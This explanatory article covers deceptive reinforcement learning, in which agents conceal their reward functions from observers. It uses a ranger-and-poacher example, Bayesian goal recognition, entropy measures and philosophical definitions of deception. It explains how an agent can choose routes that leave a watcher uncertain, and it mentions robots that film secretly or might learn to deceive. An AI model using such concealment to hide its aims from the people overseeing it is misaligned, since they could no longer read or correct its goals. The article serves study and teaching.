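# Dissimulation: how an agent conceals its reward function from an observer

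## Rewards, policies and what an observer sees

Dissimulation is deception that hides the truth, as opposed to deception that presents something false. In artificial intelligence research, the word has a narrower meaning. An agent dissimulates when it acts so that an observer cannot tell what its aim is. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an aim, such as a program, a robot or a person. Researchers usually write the aim as a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number for each action in each state, so dissimulating then means concealing the reward function from an observer.

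Wildlife patrols are a common example. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes rangers who patrol a forest to monitor its animals while poachers watch the patrols. If the rangers spend their time where the animals are, the poachers will eventually learn where that is. The rangers cannot stop patrolling, and patrolling at random wastes hours on empty ground. They need a route that still covers the animals reasonably well but reveals little about the animals' locations.

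The example is a motivation for the research, not a field finding, and field evidence supports it only in part. Poachers do respond to patrols. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) analysed 138,000 GPS waypoints from seven years of patrols in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Heavier past patrolling of an area made poaching less likely there, and heavier patrolling of neighbouring areas made it more likely, so the poachers seem to have moved to avoid patrols. This is not evidence that they were working out where the animals lived. Some poachers could get that information more easily, from rangers. Kuiper, Olivier and colleagues (2025), in *Colluding rhino poachers exploit space–time variation in opportunity and risk*, studied 560 incidents of poaching activity in a South African reserve and report that investigations there and nearby exposed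 rangers who had passed rhino and patrol locations to poaching groups. Fang, Stone and Tambe (2015), in *When Security Games Go Green*, add that poachers generally do little surveillance before they strike. Still, the people who hold the data treat it as sensitive. Kuiper and colleagues leave the ranger camps off their map, and *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* (2024), a study of a tiger reserve in Northeast China, gives only the figures that could be made public after talks with local agencies.

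The study of hidden rewards grew out of a general theory of deception by the military strategists Bell and Whaley and out of goal recognition, the branch of planning research in which a program guesses an agent's goal from its moves. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) combined the two for agents that learn from rewards. Research on privacy in reinforcement learning added the concern that anyone who recovers the reward function from a trained agent learns what the agent is for. Wang and Hegde (2019), in *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous State Spaces*, call the reward function "a succinct description of the task".

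### The decision process

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process, which Liu and colleagues write as a tuple (S, A, T, r, γ). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything that matters for the future, such as footprints if rangers follow them.

Suppose a ranger stands at a patrol post on a track that runs east and west. Rhinos come to drink two cells to the west, and there are deer one cell to the east. She gets a reward of 10 for reaching the rhinos or 4 for reaching the deer, and her patrol ends when she reaches either.

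| Symbol | Name | Meaning | On the patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | States | The situations the agent can be in | The cell where the ranger stands |
| A | Actions | What the agent can do | Step west, step east, step north |
| T(s, a, s′) | Transition function | The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | 1 on a dry track, perhaps 0.9 when the river is up |
| r(s, a) | Reward function | The number the agent receives for action a in state s | 10 for the step that reaches the rhinos, 4 for the step that reaches the deer, otherwise 0 |
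| γ | Discount factor | How much a reward loses with each step of delay | With γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for nine tenths |
| π(s) | Policy | The rule for choosing an action in each state | "At the post, go west" |
| Q(s, a) | Q-function | The total future reward expected from action a in state s, if the agent acts well afterwards | Q(post, west) = 9 |

Models of real patrols are similar but larger. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information* (2018), a ranger on a grid can move up, down, left or right, or stand still. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019), a patrol is a path through such cells, and the ranger spends at least one time step in each cell visited. The managers of the Chinese tiger reserve divide it into 21 squares, each two kilometres on a side. *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* estimates what each square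 is worth to a poacher from the distribution of roe deer, sika deer and wild boar.

The agent's task is to find a policy that makes the expected discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second, and so on. The Q-function splits this task into single choices. If the ranger at the post steps west, she receives nothing at once and 10 on the following step, so Q(post, west) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she steps east she receives 4 immediately, so Q(post, east) = 4. The optimal action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value, in symbols π(s) = argmax Q(s, a), and here it is west. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods by which an agent finds such a policy from the rewards it meets as it tries things out. Some agents, among them the ones that Chirra and colleagues study, use a stochastic policy, written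 π(a | s), which gives each action a probability and so lets the ranger go west on most days and east on some.

Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.3 changes the ranger's route, even though her reward function stays the same. The walk to the rhinos is then worth only 0.3 × 10 = 3, less than the 4 for the deer, so she turns east. An observer who infers her rewards from her route therefore also has to make some assumption about her discount factor.

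### What the actions give away

If every cell were worth the same to the ranger, she would have no reason to prefer one direction. When the cells differ in value, the Q-values of her actions differ too. She picks the action with the highest Q-value, so her choice gives an observer information about the Q-values and the rewards that determine them. The better an agent is at pursuing its reward, the more closely its behaviour depends on that reward.

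Suppose a poacher knows the track, knows that γ is 0.9, and knows that the animals are at one or both of the two places. He sees the ranger step west. If she acts optimally, he learns only that 0.9 times the value of the western place is at least the value of the eastern one. Western and eastern values of 10 and 4 satisfy this inequality, but so do 100 and 40, or 10 and 8, so he knows which place she prefers but has little idea by how much.

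The poacher's task is an example of inverse reinforcement learning, which means finding a reward function that explains an agent's behaviour. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so a method needs a rule for choosing among them. In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) look for a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a large margin, and prefer one whose values are small in total. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes deceptive reinforcement learning as the dual of this problem, because the agent produces behaviour that resists or misleads the inference.

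Most work on dissimulation gives the observer an easier task. Liu and colleagues assume a list of candidate rewards, only one of them true, and ask the observer only to say how probable each is. In their example, an escort driver in Paris has three possible destinations, each with a reward function that rewards arriving there, and somebody following the car has to judge which is the real one. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) uses the same setup, with a set of candidates that includes the true reward and at least one deceptive one. This is a strong restriction, but Liu and colleagues justify it by arguing that in strategic deception an observer usually has some idea of an actor's likely goals. For example, a poacher may not know where the rhinos are this week but can probably name the waterholes.

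### Bayes' rule and entropy

An observer with a list of candidates needs a way to change its mind as actions come in, and Bayes' rule provides it. Write o for the observed actions and rᵢ for one of the candidate rewards. Then

P(rᵢ | o) = P(o | rᵢ) × P(rᵢ) / Σⱼ P(o | rⱼ) × P(rⱼ).

The prior, P(rᵢ), is the probability the observer gave to candidate rᵢ before seeing the actions. The likelihood, P(o | rᵢ), is the probability of seeing those actions from an agent that pursues rᵢ. The posterior, P(rᵢ | o), is the probability the observer gives to rᵢ after seeing them. The sum in the denominator makes the posteriors of all the candidates add up to 1.

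Suppose the poacher starts with two candidates, animals in the west and animals in the east, and gives each a probability of one half. Rangers are not perfectly predictable, so he assumes that a ranger steps west 80 per cent of the time if her animals are in the west and 20 per cent of the time if they are in the east. After he sees the ranger step west, his posterior for "west" is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. If she steps west again, and he treats the steps as independent given the reward, it rises to about 0.94.

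Entropy turns a set of probabilities like these into one measure of how uncertain the observer still is. Claude Shannon's formula is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate and the answer comes out in bits. Two equally likely candidates give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and a candidate with probability 1 gives 0. The poacher began at 1 bit. One step west took him down to about 0.72, and the next to about 0.32. Entropy measures only how sure he is, and takes no account of whether he is right: a poacher convinced of the wrong waterhole also has an entropy of 0.

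The ranger could instead climb the ridge north of the post, from which she can reach either place in two more steps. If a ranger with animals in the west would take the ridge path just as often as one with animals in the east, the two likelihoods are equal and cancel in Bayes' rule. A poacher who sees her climb the ridge then still gives each place a probability of one half and has 1 bit of uncertainty. But she now reaches the rhinos on the third step instead of the second, so her reward of 10 is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, compared with 9 by the direct route. Dissimulation in the formal models consists of finding moves like this and deciding how much reward to give up for them.

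The calculation depends on the likelihoods, which come from the poacher's beliefs about how rangers behave. A naive observer, who assumes that the agent pursues its reward without hiding anything, will draw different conclusions from the same walk than a suspicious one. Rangers can also make inferences about poachers. In the planning method of Fang and colleagues, they learn how poachers weigh the chance of getting caught against the prize by applying Bayes' rule to the attacks they discover.

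### Reward, policy and location

A ranger may want to keep her location, policy or reward function private, and these are easy to confuse. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) deals with location. Attackers approaching a target may see whether anyone is guarding it, and the defender plans for the chance that such information leaks. The paper does not address why the target is worth guarding.

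An example from Fang and colleagues shows how an agent can benefit when an observer's view of its policy is outdated. A ranger guards one of two areas each day, and both areas matter equally, so she has no secret preference between them. For a year she has chosen at random and stopped half of the snares. The poachers revise their plans every two weeks based on what they last saw her do. If she spends the first half of January in one area, she still stops half of the snares, because the poachers are relying on last year's pattern. By mid-January they have noticed and moved all their snares to the other area, so she moves there too and stops all of them. Over the month she stops 75 per cent, and the gain comes entirely from the poachers' delay in responding to her current policy.

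Privacy of the reward function is separate from both. The ranger on the ridge is in plain view, but her reward function is still private. A poacher who steals last season's patrol records may learn where the animals are without learning where the rangers are tonight. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) makes a related distinction between earlier methods that protect an agent's trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through, and those that protect its reward function.

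A formal privacy guarantee for the policy may still leave the reward exposed. Prakash and colleagues trained agents with differential privacy, a technique that adds a measured amount of noise so that similar reward functions yield nearly indistinguishable results. They used eight such training methods on 24 grid worlds, then gave each policy to an inverse reinforcement learning program, which tried to rebuild the original reward. The error in the rebuilt reward did not depend on how strict the privacy setting was. Their attacker knew the environment and the complete policy, which is more than someone watching the agent would usually know, and the grids had at most a hundred cells. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that noise in training will automatically protect the reward.

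Models of dissimulation assume that the observer knows a great deal. In Liu and colleagues' model, the observer sees the agent's states and actions as they happen and knows every candidate reward function in full. The agent has to hide only which of them it is pursuing.

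## Deceiving about oneself, and hiding as against pretending

An agent that conceals its reward function hides information about itself, much as a buyer might hide how much she wants a used car. She has wanted one like it for years, but she shrugs and mentions that she has two others to see. The seller tells her that the gearbox is sound, although he knows it is failing. Both are trying to influence the price, but he deceives her about the car, while she tries to hide something about herself.

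The ethicist John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, uses the same distinction to classify deception by robots. External state deception concerns something outside the robot, as when a diagnostic robot gives a patient a false picture of his health so that he pays for treatment he does not need. Deception about the robot itself takes two forms. In superficial state deception, the robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals one that it has, as when a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps filming. Concealing a reward function is hidden state deception in which the agent hides an aim instead of a capacity.

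### Facts about the world and facts about the agent

In game theory, the buyer's secret is part of the buyer's "type", a term that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi and covers whatever is private to a player. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) defines a type as the player's beliefs together with fixed traits, such as what the player can sense and the utility function, which plays the role of the reward function here. The beliefs might be about whether there is milk in the refrigerator or whether a stranger is a friend or a foe, and the player revises both by Bayes' rule.

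The distinction makes little difference to the calculation in one of the games that Alon and colleagues study. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, and only one of the two players learns which. The second player has to infer it from the first player's moves. The hidden table is a fact about both the game and what the first player is trying to get, and the second player's calculation is the same under either description. The same is true in the car example. Suppose the buyer starts with a probability of one half that the gearbox is sound, and believes that sellers offer a warranty 80 per cent of the time when it is and 20 per cent of the time when it is not. If this seller offers one, her probability that the gearbox is sound rises to 0.8, the same probability the poacher gave to "west" after he saw the ranger take one step.

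Some economists do distinguish the two. In an analysis of auctions, Roger Myerson gives two reasons why bidders may not know what a painting is worth to a rival. They may not know how much he enjoys looking at it, which Myerson calls preference uncertainty, or he may know whether it is an old master or a copy, which he calls quality uncertainty. Myerson considers the distinction very important. Learning that a rival knows the painting is a copy gives the other bidders a reason to value it less. Learning only that he loves it may change how they bid, but the painting is worth as much to them as before. Likewise, a car is worth less to the buyer if its gearbox is failing, but how much she wants the car affects only the price the seller can charge.

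The ranger's secret falls on both sides of Myerson's distinction. Her reward function is a fact about her, but it favours the west because the rhinos are there, which is a fact about the world. The poacher cares about her preferences only because they reveal where the rhinos are, and he could learn that without observing her, by looking for dung and tracks.

Deceiving someone about an object differs from deceiving them about oneself, even where the mathematics is the same, because they can test the object independently. Suppose that sellers of failing cars offer warranties just as often as sellers of sound ones. A warranty offer then leaves the buyer's probability that the car is sound at one half. So she pays a mechanic, whose test passes 95 per cent of sound gearboxes and 5 per cent of failing ones. If the car passes, her probability rises to 0.95. The seller cannot choose the result unless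 he tampers with the gearbox or bribes the mechanic. He has no similar test for how much the buyer wants the car, and can only watch her behaviour, which she controls.

Danaher gives a general reason for this. People know their own feelings directly but can judge the feelings of others only by behaviour. He advises anyone who doubts an apparent capacity to observe more behaviour and check whether it is complete and consistent. If a robot has eyes painted on its face, for example, one can check whether its gaze follows people around the room and whether it can describe what they are wearing. This works well against a crude pretence, but it is less obviously useful against an agent that has planned its whole route with the observer in mind, because each further step comes from the same plan.

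Few people control their behaviour that thoroughly. *Malingering of Psychotic Symptoms in Psychiatric Settings* (Bellman, Chinthalapally and colleagues, 2022) describes a man of 34 whom the police brought to hospital for assessment. He was calm and polite and denied having any mental health problem. However, his records contained a diagnosis of schizoaffective disorder and several earlier admissions, and staff sometimes noticed him behaving as if someone were with him when he was alone. His illness was an inner state, but it had led to records he could not alter and signs he did not manage to suppress. This is one case, and Bellman and colleagues warn that concealed psychotic symptoms can be very hard to identify. Still, it suggests that inner and outer facts differ in degree, with inner states being harder to check by an amount that depends on what else they have affected.

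If the agent is a program, an observer might be able to inspect it. The agents that Liu and colleagues built store one Q-function for the real reward and one for each false candidate, and they use the real one to make sure they keep making progress. Anyone who could read the code and the stored values could identify the real reward without watching the agent move. Someone following the car through Paris has no such access. The attacker in Prakash and colleagues' experiments falls between these two cases, because it had the complete policy but still had to infer the reward.

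### Bacon's degrees and Whaley's tactics

Writers on deception have long distinguished hiding the truth from presenting something false. In *Faces in disguise. Masks, concealment, and deceit*, Gramigna (2022) collects nearly a dozen versions of this distinction, including the Latin pair *suppressio veri* (suppressing the truth) and *suggestio falsi* (suggesting something false), which he credits to Hugo Grotius.

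Francis Bacon's essay "Of Simulation and Dissimulation" distinguishes three degrees of self-concealment. A man practises secrecy when he gives others nothing from which they could tell what he is, dissimulation when he "lets fall signs and arguments" that he is not what he is, and simulation when he actively pretends to be what he is not. Gramigna places them on a scale, with secrecy at zero, dissimulation on the negative side and simulation on the positive. Bacon also ranked them by blame, with simulation the most culpable.

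Bacon used "dissimulation" for something more active than the word now suggests. A ranger who practised it would drop misleading hints that the west does not interest her. If she only kept quiet about her interests, Bacon would call that secrecy. He doubted that anyone could stay secretive for long, because people keep asking a secretive man questions and draw conclusions from his silence until he has to give some false sign.

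An agent in a Markov decision process is in that position from the first step, because it must act in every state, even if only by standing still, and the observer sees each action. Secrecy in Bacon's sense is therefore impossible, but the agent can still choose actions that fit every candidate reward equally well, as the ranger does when she climbs the ridge. She gives the poacher signs, but none of them favours the wrong waterhole. Dissimulation in the formal models thus lies between Bacon's first two degrees, because the observer learns as little from the agent's visible actions as he would from secrecy.

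Liu and colleagues take their terms from Bell and Whaley, who define deception as "the distortion of perceived reality". The definition is morally neutral. According to Bell and Whaley, there are only two ways to deceive, hiding the true and showing the false, and each has three variations. The table below lists Whaley's names for the six tactics, with the short descriptions that Gramigna reports. The last column applies each tactic to a ranger who wants to hide that her rhinos are in the west.

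| Tactic | Kind | How it works | What the ranger might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Hiding | Making the real thing invisible | Walk the same loop past every waterhole each day, so that her route would be no different if the rhinos were elsewhere |
| Repackaging | Hiding | Disguising it | Take water samples at the rhinos' pool, so that her visits look like a survey of the river |
| Dazzling | Hiding | Confusing the observer | Double back and stop at so many places that the poacher cannot pick out the one she cares about |
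| Mimicking | Showing | Having one thing imitate another | Take the route of a ranger whose animals are in the east |
| Inventing | Showing | Displaying another reality | Build a watch-post at a dry pool, as if to protect a herd that does not exist |
| Decoying | Showing | Diverting attention | Leave her truck in the east with its lights on and walk west in the dark |

The two halves of the table overlap. The water samples hide the ranger's interest in rhinos by showing an interest in the river. Gramigna accepts that hiding and showing work together in practice, and he repeats a historical example from Bell and Whaley's work. Enslaved people in the United States feigned laziness and stupidity in front of their masters as a form of resistance, a strategy known as "masking". They concealed their real character by displaying a false one, which by Whaley's list is at least as much mimicking as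 masking. A similar problem arises in psychiatry, where Bellman and colleagues describe dissimulation as obscuring the truth without presenting false information, but their patient presented false information when he denied his past illness.

Which side of the line an action falls on can also depend on who is watching. Suppose the path up the ridge veers a little to the east, and a poacher has noticed that rangers climb it on 30 per cent of days when their animals are in the east and on 10 per cent of days when they are in the west. He starts at one half and sees the ranger climb. His posterior for "west" is now

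(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.25.

The ranger meant only to keep the first poacher guessing, but her climb made him think the wrong waterhole more likely. A second poacher, who thinks the ridge equally likely in both cases, watches the same climb and still gives each waterhole a probability of one half. Her walk therefore works as simulation for the first poacher and as dissimulation for the second.

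An agent can lead a distrustful observer to a false belief without saying or doing anything false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, Pavel is going to Pinsk and tells Trofim so. He expects Trofim to disbelieve him and conclude that he is going to Minsk, and Trofim does.

### Whether hiding is deceiving

Pavel leaves Trofim with a false belief. The second poacher has no false belief about the rhinos, because he is as unsure as he was before, so some philosophers would say that the ranger has not deceived him.

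The traditional definition of deceiving, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is a success verb, so an attempt that produces no false belief does not count. Thomas Carson's definition also covers causing someone to persist in a false belief. James Mahon adds that the deceiver must do this by means of evidence. Andrew deceives Ben if Ben comes to believe in English vampires by reading Andrew's persuasive book about them, but not if Andrew gives him that belief with a drug. None of these definitions requires the deceiver to use words. In an example the encyclopedia takes from Kant, someone packs a bag as though leaving on holiday in order to catch a thief.

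A ranger's route is evidence in Mahon's sense, so the only condition for deception that is missing is a false belief. Mahon insists on this condition. Keeping a person ignorant is different from making him mistaken, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking that it is Riga. An extreme case is the company in the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, which erases its clients' memories of past relationships. On this view, the erasure makes the clients ignorant but does not deceive them. By the same reasoning, the ranger on the ridge keeps the poacher ignorant about the rhinos but does not deceive him.

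One reply is to adopt a broader definition of deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, in a 1977 paper that much of the later debate cites, recognise "negative deception", in which someone causes another person to lose a true belief or prevents him from gaining one. Hiding part of a newspaper to keep someone from learning about a distant earthquake would qualify. They also allow deception by omission, where the deceiver merely lets the other person remain without the truth. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a study of research on human performance, also counts withholding information as deception. On either account the ranger deceives the poacher, because she stops him from learning where the animals are.

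This reply makes a great deal count as deception. Someone who draws the curtains would be deceiving the neighbours, because it prevents them from acquiring true beliefs about the living room. Chisholm and Feehan concede that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception. Liu and colleagues start from the psychologists' view that deception fosters or maintains false belief, and say that computer science had to widen this definition because machines may have no beliefs and because deception can benefit the person deceived. Both points may be right, but neither explains why keeping someone ignorant should count as deception. A program that watches an agent may hold probabilities instead of beliefs, but we can still ask whether a probability of one half is a mistake.

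The survey *AI Deception* requires only that the receiver's belief differ from the signaller's; the belief need not be false. On a generous reading, this covers the poacher, who assigns a probability of one half while the ranger is certain. But the definition would then apply to nearly anyone who acts on less information than someone else has, provided that the better-informed person's signals influenced them and that person gains.

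A better argument for the broad definition is that hiding and lying have similar effects. Gramigna quotes Guy Durandin, a French writer on lying, who thought that concealment might be the source and model of every lie. A prey animal that hides removes the information its predator was about to act on, and a liar also alters the signs by which an adversary judges. Strategists therefore have good reason to study hiding and lying together, although the two are not equally effective. A poacher who has one snare and no idea which of two waterholes to choose will pick the right one about half the time, but he will never pick it if the ranger has convinced him to choose the other.

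Ordinary opinion gives the broad definition some support. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people to read one of three stories and judge its robot. In the story about a hidden state, a housekeeping robot in a holiday rental films the guest while it cleans, and nothing about it shows that it has a camera. Readers rated this robot more deceptive than one that tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon, although only the second robot says anything untrue. They also approved of the filming robot least. This is striking because, as the National Academies report, people usually attach less moral weight to deception by omission than by commission. But the study used only one story for each kind of deception, and the stories differ in other ways. The lie about the husband spares someone pain,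 and secret filming invades privacy whether or not it counts as deception. The guest also presumably believed, falsely, that the robot was only cleaning.

A second reply keeps the requirement of a false belief but finds that belief elsewhere. In a passage reproduced in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, the philosopher Joseph Ellin counts withholding information as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. A naive observer draws such a conclusion. When the ranger climbs the ridge to keep him guessing, he still thinks she is only pursuing her reward. He therefore has a false belief about how she chooses her route, even though he has none about where the animals are.

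Danaher's account of robotic deception leads to the same conclusion. On his account, deception requires a signal that violates people's normal expectations about such signals, and the violation must serve an ulterior end. People expect someone who walks across a valley to be heading for whatever she wants there. The ranger exploits this expectation, and her ulterior end is to leave the poacher uncertain.

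It is less clear that the ranger causes the poacher's false belief, since he arrived with it. Carson's definition allows for causing someone to persist in a false belief, and Chisholm and Feehan's test for this is whether the person would have given up the belief without the deceiver's action. If the ranger had walked straight to the rhinos, the poacher would have kept his assumption, and it would have been correct. Her climb makes the assumption false, but it is not why he keeps it. Her behavior better fits Chisholm and Feehan's category of omission, since she allows him to go on believing something that she could correct.

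The following example shows where the second reply fails. A courier leaves the depot with a parcel for one of two addresses and would prefer that nobody knew which. Both lie five blocks north along the same road, one just to the left at the end and the other just to the right. The shortest route to either begins with those five blocks, so she takes it. A man watching her starts with a probability of one half for each address. He knows that a courier bound for either would go north, so the likelihoods are equal, and after five blocks his probabilities are still one half.

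He is right that she is taking the shortest route to her customer, that she chose it in order to deliver the parcel, and that the two addresses are equally likely given what he has seen. Nothing he believes is false, yet he has 1 bit of uncertainty, exactly as much as the poacher has when the ranger is on the ridge. The broad definition would make the courier a deceiver if she was glad to keep him in ignorance, which seems a harsh description of someone who went the quickest way. On the second reply, the ranger deceives and the courier does not. That is closer to how people normally use the word, but it leaves some successful concealment outside deception.

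The second reply also depends on the observer being naive. When Liu and colleagues present their escort driver in Paris, they ask the reader to guess the destination "knowing that the driver may be deceiving you". An observer given this warning can be right about how the driver chooses his turns and still not know where he is going. If this is deception, it can only be the negative kind. Entropy can't settle whether it is deception, because it doesn't measure what the observer believes about the agent's reasons.

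### Deception without intent

The courier's case would look different if she had picked the road because it gave nothing away. Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires an intention to deceive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steffi tells Paul there is a talk on Lewis and the Christians. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Chisholm and Feehan allow that deception can be unintentional, so for them Steffi has deceived Paul. Carson and many others reserve "deceive" for intentional acts and say she has only misled him.

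Writers on machines often leave intent out of their definitions of deception because it is doubtful that machines have any. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, propose focusing on the deceived instead of the deceiver, and argue that a robot can create false beliefs without anyone intending it to. *AI Deception* also defines deception by its effects: the receiver forms a belief and the system benefits. These definitions are easy to apply to programs. But a definition based only on the observer cannot distinguish an agent that works to keep the observer uncertain from one whose best route happens to be uninformative.

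For a program optimised to conceal, one can draw that distinction without settling whether it has intentions. Liu and colleagues write a typical objective for such an agent as

L = (1 − ω) × r + ω × d,

where r is the ordinary reward, d is some measure of how well the agent is deceiving the observer, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. If a designer sets ω to 0, the ranger program goes west to the rhinos. If he raises it far enough, the program climbs the ridge. The effect on the observer is therefore part of the explanation of why the program climbs. A courier program would go north at either setting, so concealment does not explain its route, however little the watcher learns. This comparison captures much of what people want to know when they ask whether someone hid a thing on purpose. It does require access to the program, which the poacher does not have.

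It also leaves open whose purpose the concealment serves. Danaher calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano writes the love letters that another man sends. The ulterior purpose behind a deceptive signal may be the robot's, or that of whoever built or controls it. In Rosero and colleagues' study, many of the people who read about the filming robot thought that someone besides the robot, such as its designers, was also engaged in the deception. This seems right for an objective like the one above, because a person decided that concealment should count and how much. Danaher also allows that a sophisticated robot might learn to deceive as a step towards some different goal. In that case nobody has written down a weight for concealment, so an investigator has no ω to set to 0.

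## The naive observer and the measurement of concealment

Calculating d, the deception term in the objective (1 − ω) × r + ω × d, requires a model of what the observer believes after each action. Most work on dissimulation uses a naive observer, who starts with a list of candidate rewards, calculates how much value the agent's actions gave up under each, and converts the results into probabilities.

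### Building the observer

Suppose a ranger starts at (0, 0) on a grid, where each move up, down, left or right gives her a reward of −1. Her rhinos are at waterhole A, at (−2, 3), and she receives 10 for arriving there. Waterhole B, at (2, 3), is empty. There is no discounting. A poacher watching her knows about both waterholes and assigns a probability of one half to each of two candidate reward functions, one that gives 10 at A and one that gives 10 at B.

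Both waterholes are five moves away. If the reward is at A, stepping up or left keeps the ranger on a shortest route, so the Q-value of either move is 10 − 5 = 5. Stepping right or down takes her further from A, so she needs seven moves in total and the Q-value is 3.

The Q-difference of an action is its Q-value minus the highest Q-value available in the same state. It is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. Liu and colleagues add up the Q-differences of all the observed actions:

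Δᵢ(o) = Σ [Qᵢ(s, a) − maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s, a′)]

Here i stands for one of the candidate rewards, and the sum runs over every state and action in the observed sequence o. The posterior of a candidate is then proportional to its prior times the exponential of this sum:

P(rᵢ | o) = P(rᵢ) exp(Δᵢ(o)) / Σⱼ P(rⱼ) exp(Δⱼ(o))

This is Bayes' rule with exp(Δ) in place of the likelihood. A candidate under which the actions wasted nothing gets exp(0) = 1, and a candidate under which they wasted two moves gets exp(−2), or about 0.14. The table shows the result for each first move the ranger could make.

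| First move | Q-difference for A | Q-difference for B | Posterior of A | Posterior of B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| Left | 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.53 bits |
| Right | −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.53 bits |
| Down | −2 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit |

A step up or down doesn't change the poacher's probabilities, but a step down adds two moves to the ranger's walk and a step up adds none. She can go up three times, to (0, 3), and he will still give each waterhole a probability of one half. His posterior for A rises to 0.88 only when she turns left, and it reaches 0.98 as she arrives. Her walk takes five moves, the same as any other shortest route.

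Unlike the formula above, the one that Liu and colleagues print leaves the priors out of the denominator and multiplies the whole fraction by P(rᵢ), so the results do not add up to 1. For a step left, it gives 0.44 and 0.06. With equal priors this matters little, because the total is always one half and dividing by it restores the right answer. With unequal priors the total varies between actions, so comparing them without correcting for this can rank them wrongly. Suppose the poacher begins by giving A a probability of only 0.2. A step up leaves that probability unchanged, with an entropy of 0.72 bits, while a step left raises it to 0.65 and the entropy to 0.94 bits. Calculating entropy from the uncorrected numbers reverses the order, giving 0.86 for up and 0.76 for left. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) repeats the printed version. *Deceptive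 Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) includes the priors in the denominator of its observer's formula.

### Where the formula comes from

The naive observer comes from goal recognition. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) kept a goal as a candidate only if some optimal plan for it fitted the observed actions. This test is too strict for agents that make mistakes. If the ranger's first step is down, no optimal plan for either waterhole fits, and the observer has no candidate goals left.

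A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the strict test with probabilities. For each goal, they compute the lowest cost of a plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest cost of one that does not. The lower the first cost is compared with the second, the more probable the goal. Suppose the ranger steps left. The lowest cost of reaching A is 5 with or without that step, while the lowest cost of reaching B is 7 with it and 5 without. With its one adjustable constant set to 1, their formula gives A a posterior of 0.81, compared with 0.88 from Q-differences.

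The method recognises honest agents well. In one test, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. After a tenth of the agent's actions, an average of six words tied for most probable, and the right word was always among them. After all the actions, the average fell to 1.13. These figures come from only 15 problems, in which the agent followed an optimal plan, but they suggest that such an observer poses a risk to an agent with something to hide.

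The cost method and the Q-difference method can disagree. Suppose a third waterhole, M, is at (0, 3), and the ranger steps up. The step lies on a shortest route to all three waterholes, so every Q-difference is 0 and each waterhole keeps a probability of one third. Under Ramírez and Geffner's formula, M rises to 0.47. Any other step would have added two moves to a route to M, while a ranger bound for A or B could just as well have stepped sideways. This seems the better inference, because a ranger bound for M was more likely to step up. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, nevertheless recommend replacing the second cost with the ordinary shortest-path cost, which is quicker to compute. They prove that for routes this changes the result in only one case, the one M illustrates.

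Liu and colleagues put Q-values where the earlier work had path costs, so the observer can also handle rewards that have nothing to do with distance. On the grid the two are closely related. Adding up the Q-differences along a walk gives

Δᵢ = (distance from start to i) − (distance from present cell to i) − (moves so far).

The number of moves is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the poacher computes his posterior. He only needs to know where the ranger started and where she is now. Masters and Sardina show that an observer can rank goals in this way from the agent's current location. They suggest that an airport could work out in advance where a person's presence most strongly indicates a particular boarding gate, and watch those places instead of following everyone. Savas and colleagues obtain a similar result when the outcome of a move is partly random. With discounting,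 the terms in the sum of Q-differences no longer cancel exactly.

This kind of observer forgets detours. If the ranger steps down and then back up, the poacher's probabilities return to what they were before she moved, because the two wasted moves lengthen her route to either waterhole equally.

### What the observer takes for granted

In his calculation, the poacher assumes that the ranger acts almost optimally, that her real reward is on his list, that he sees everything she does, and that she is not trying to hide anything.

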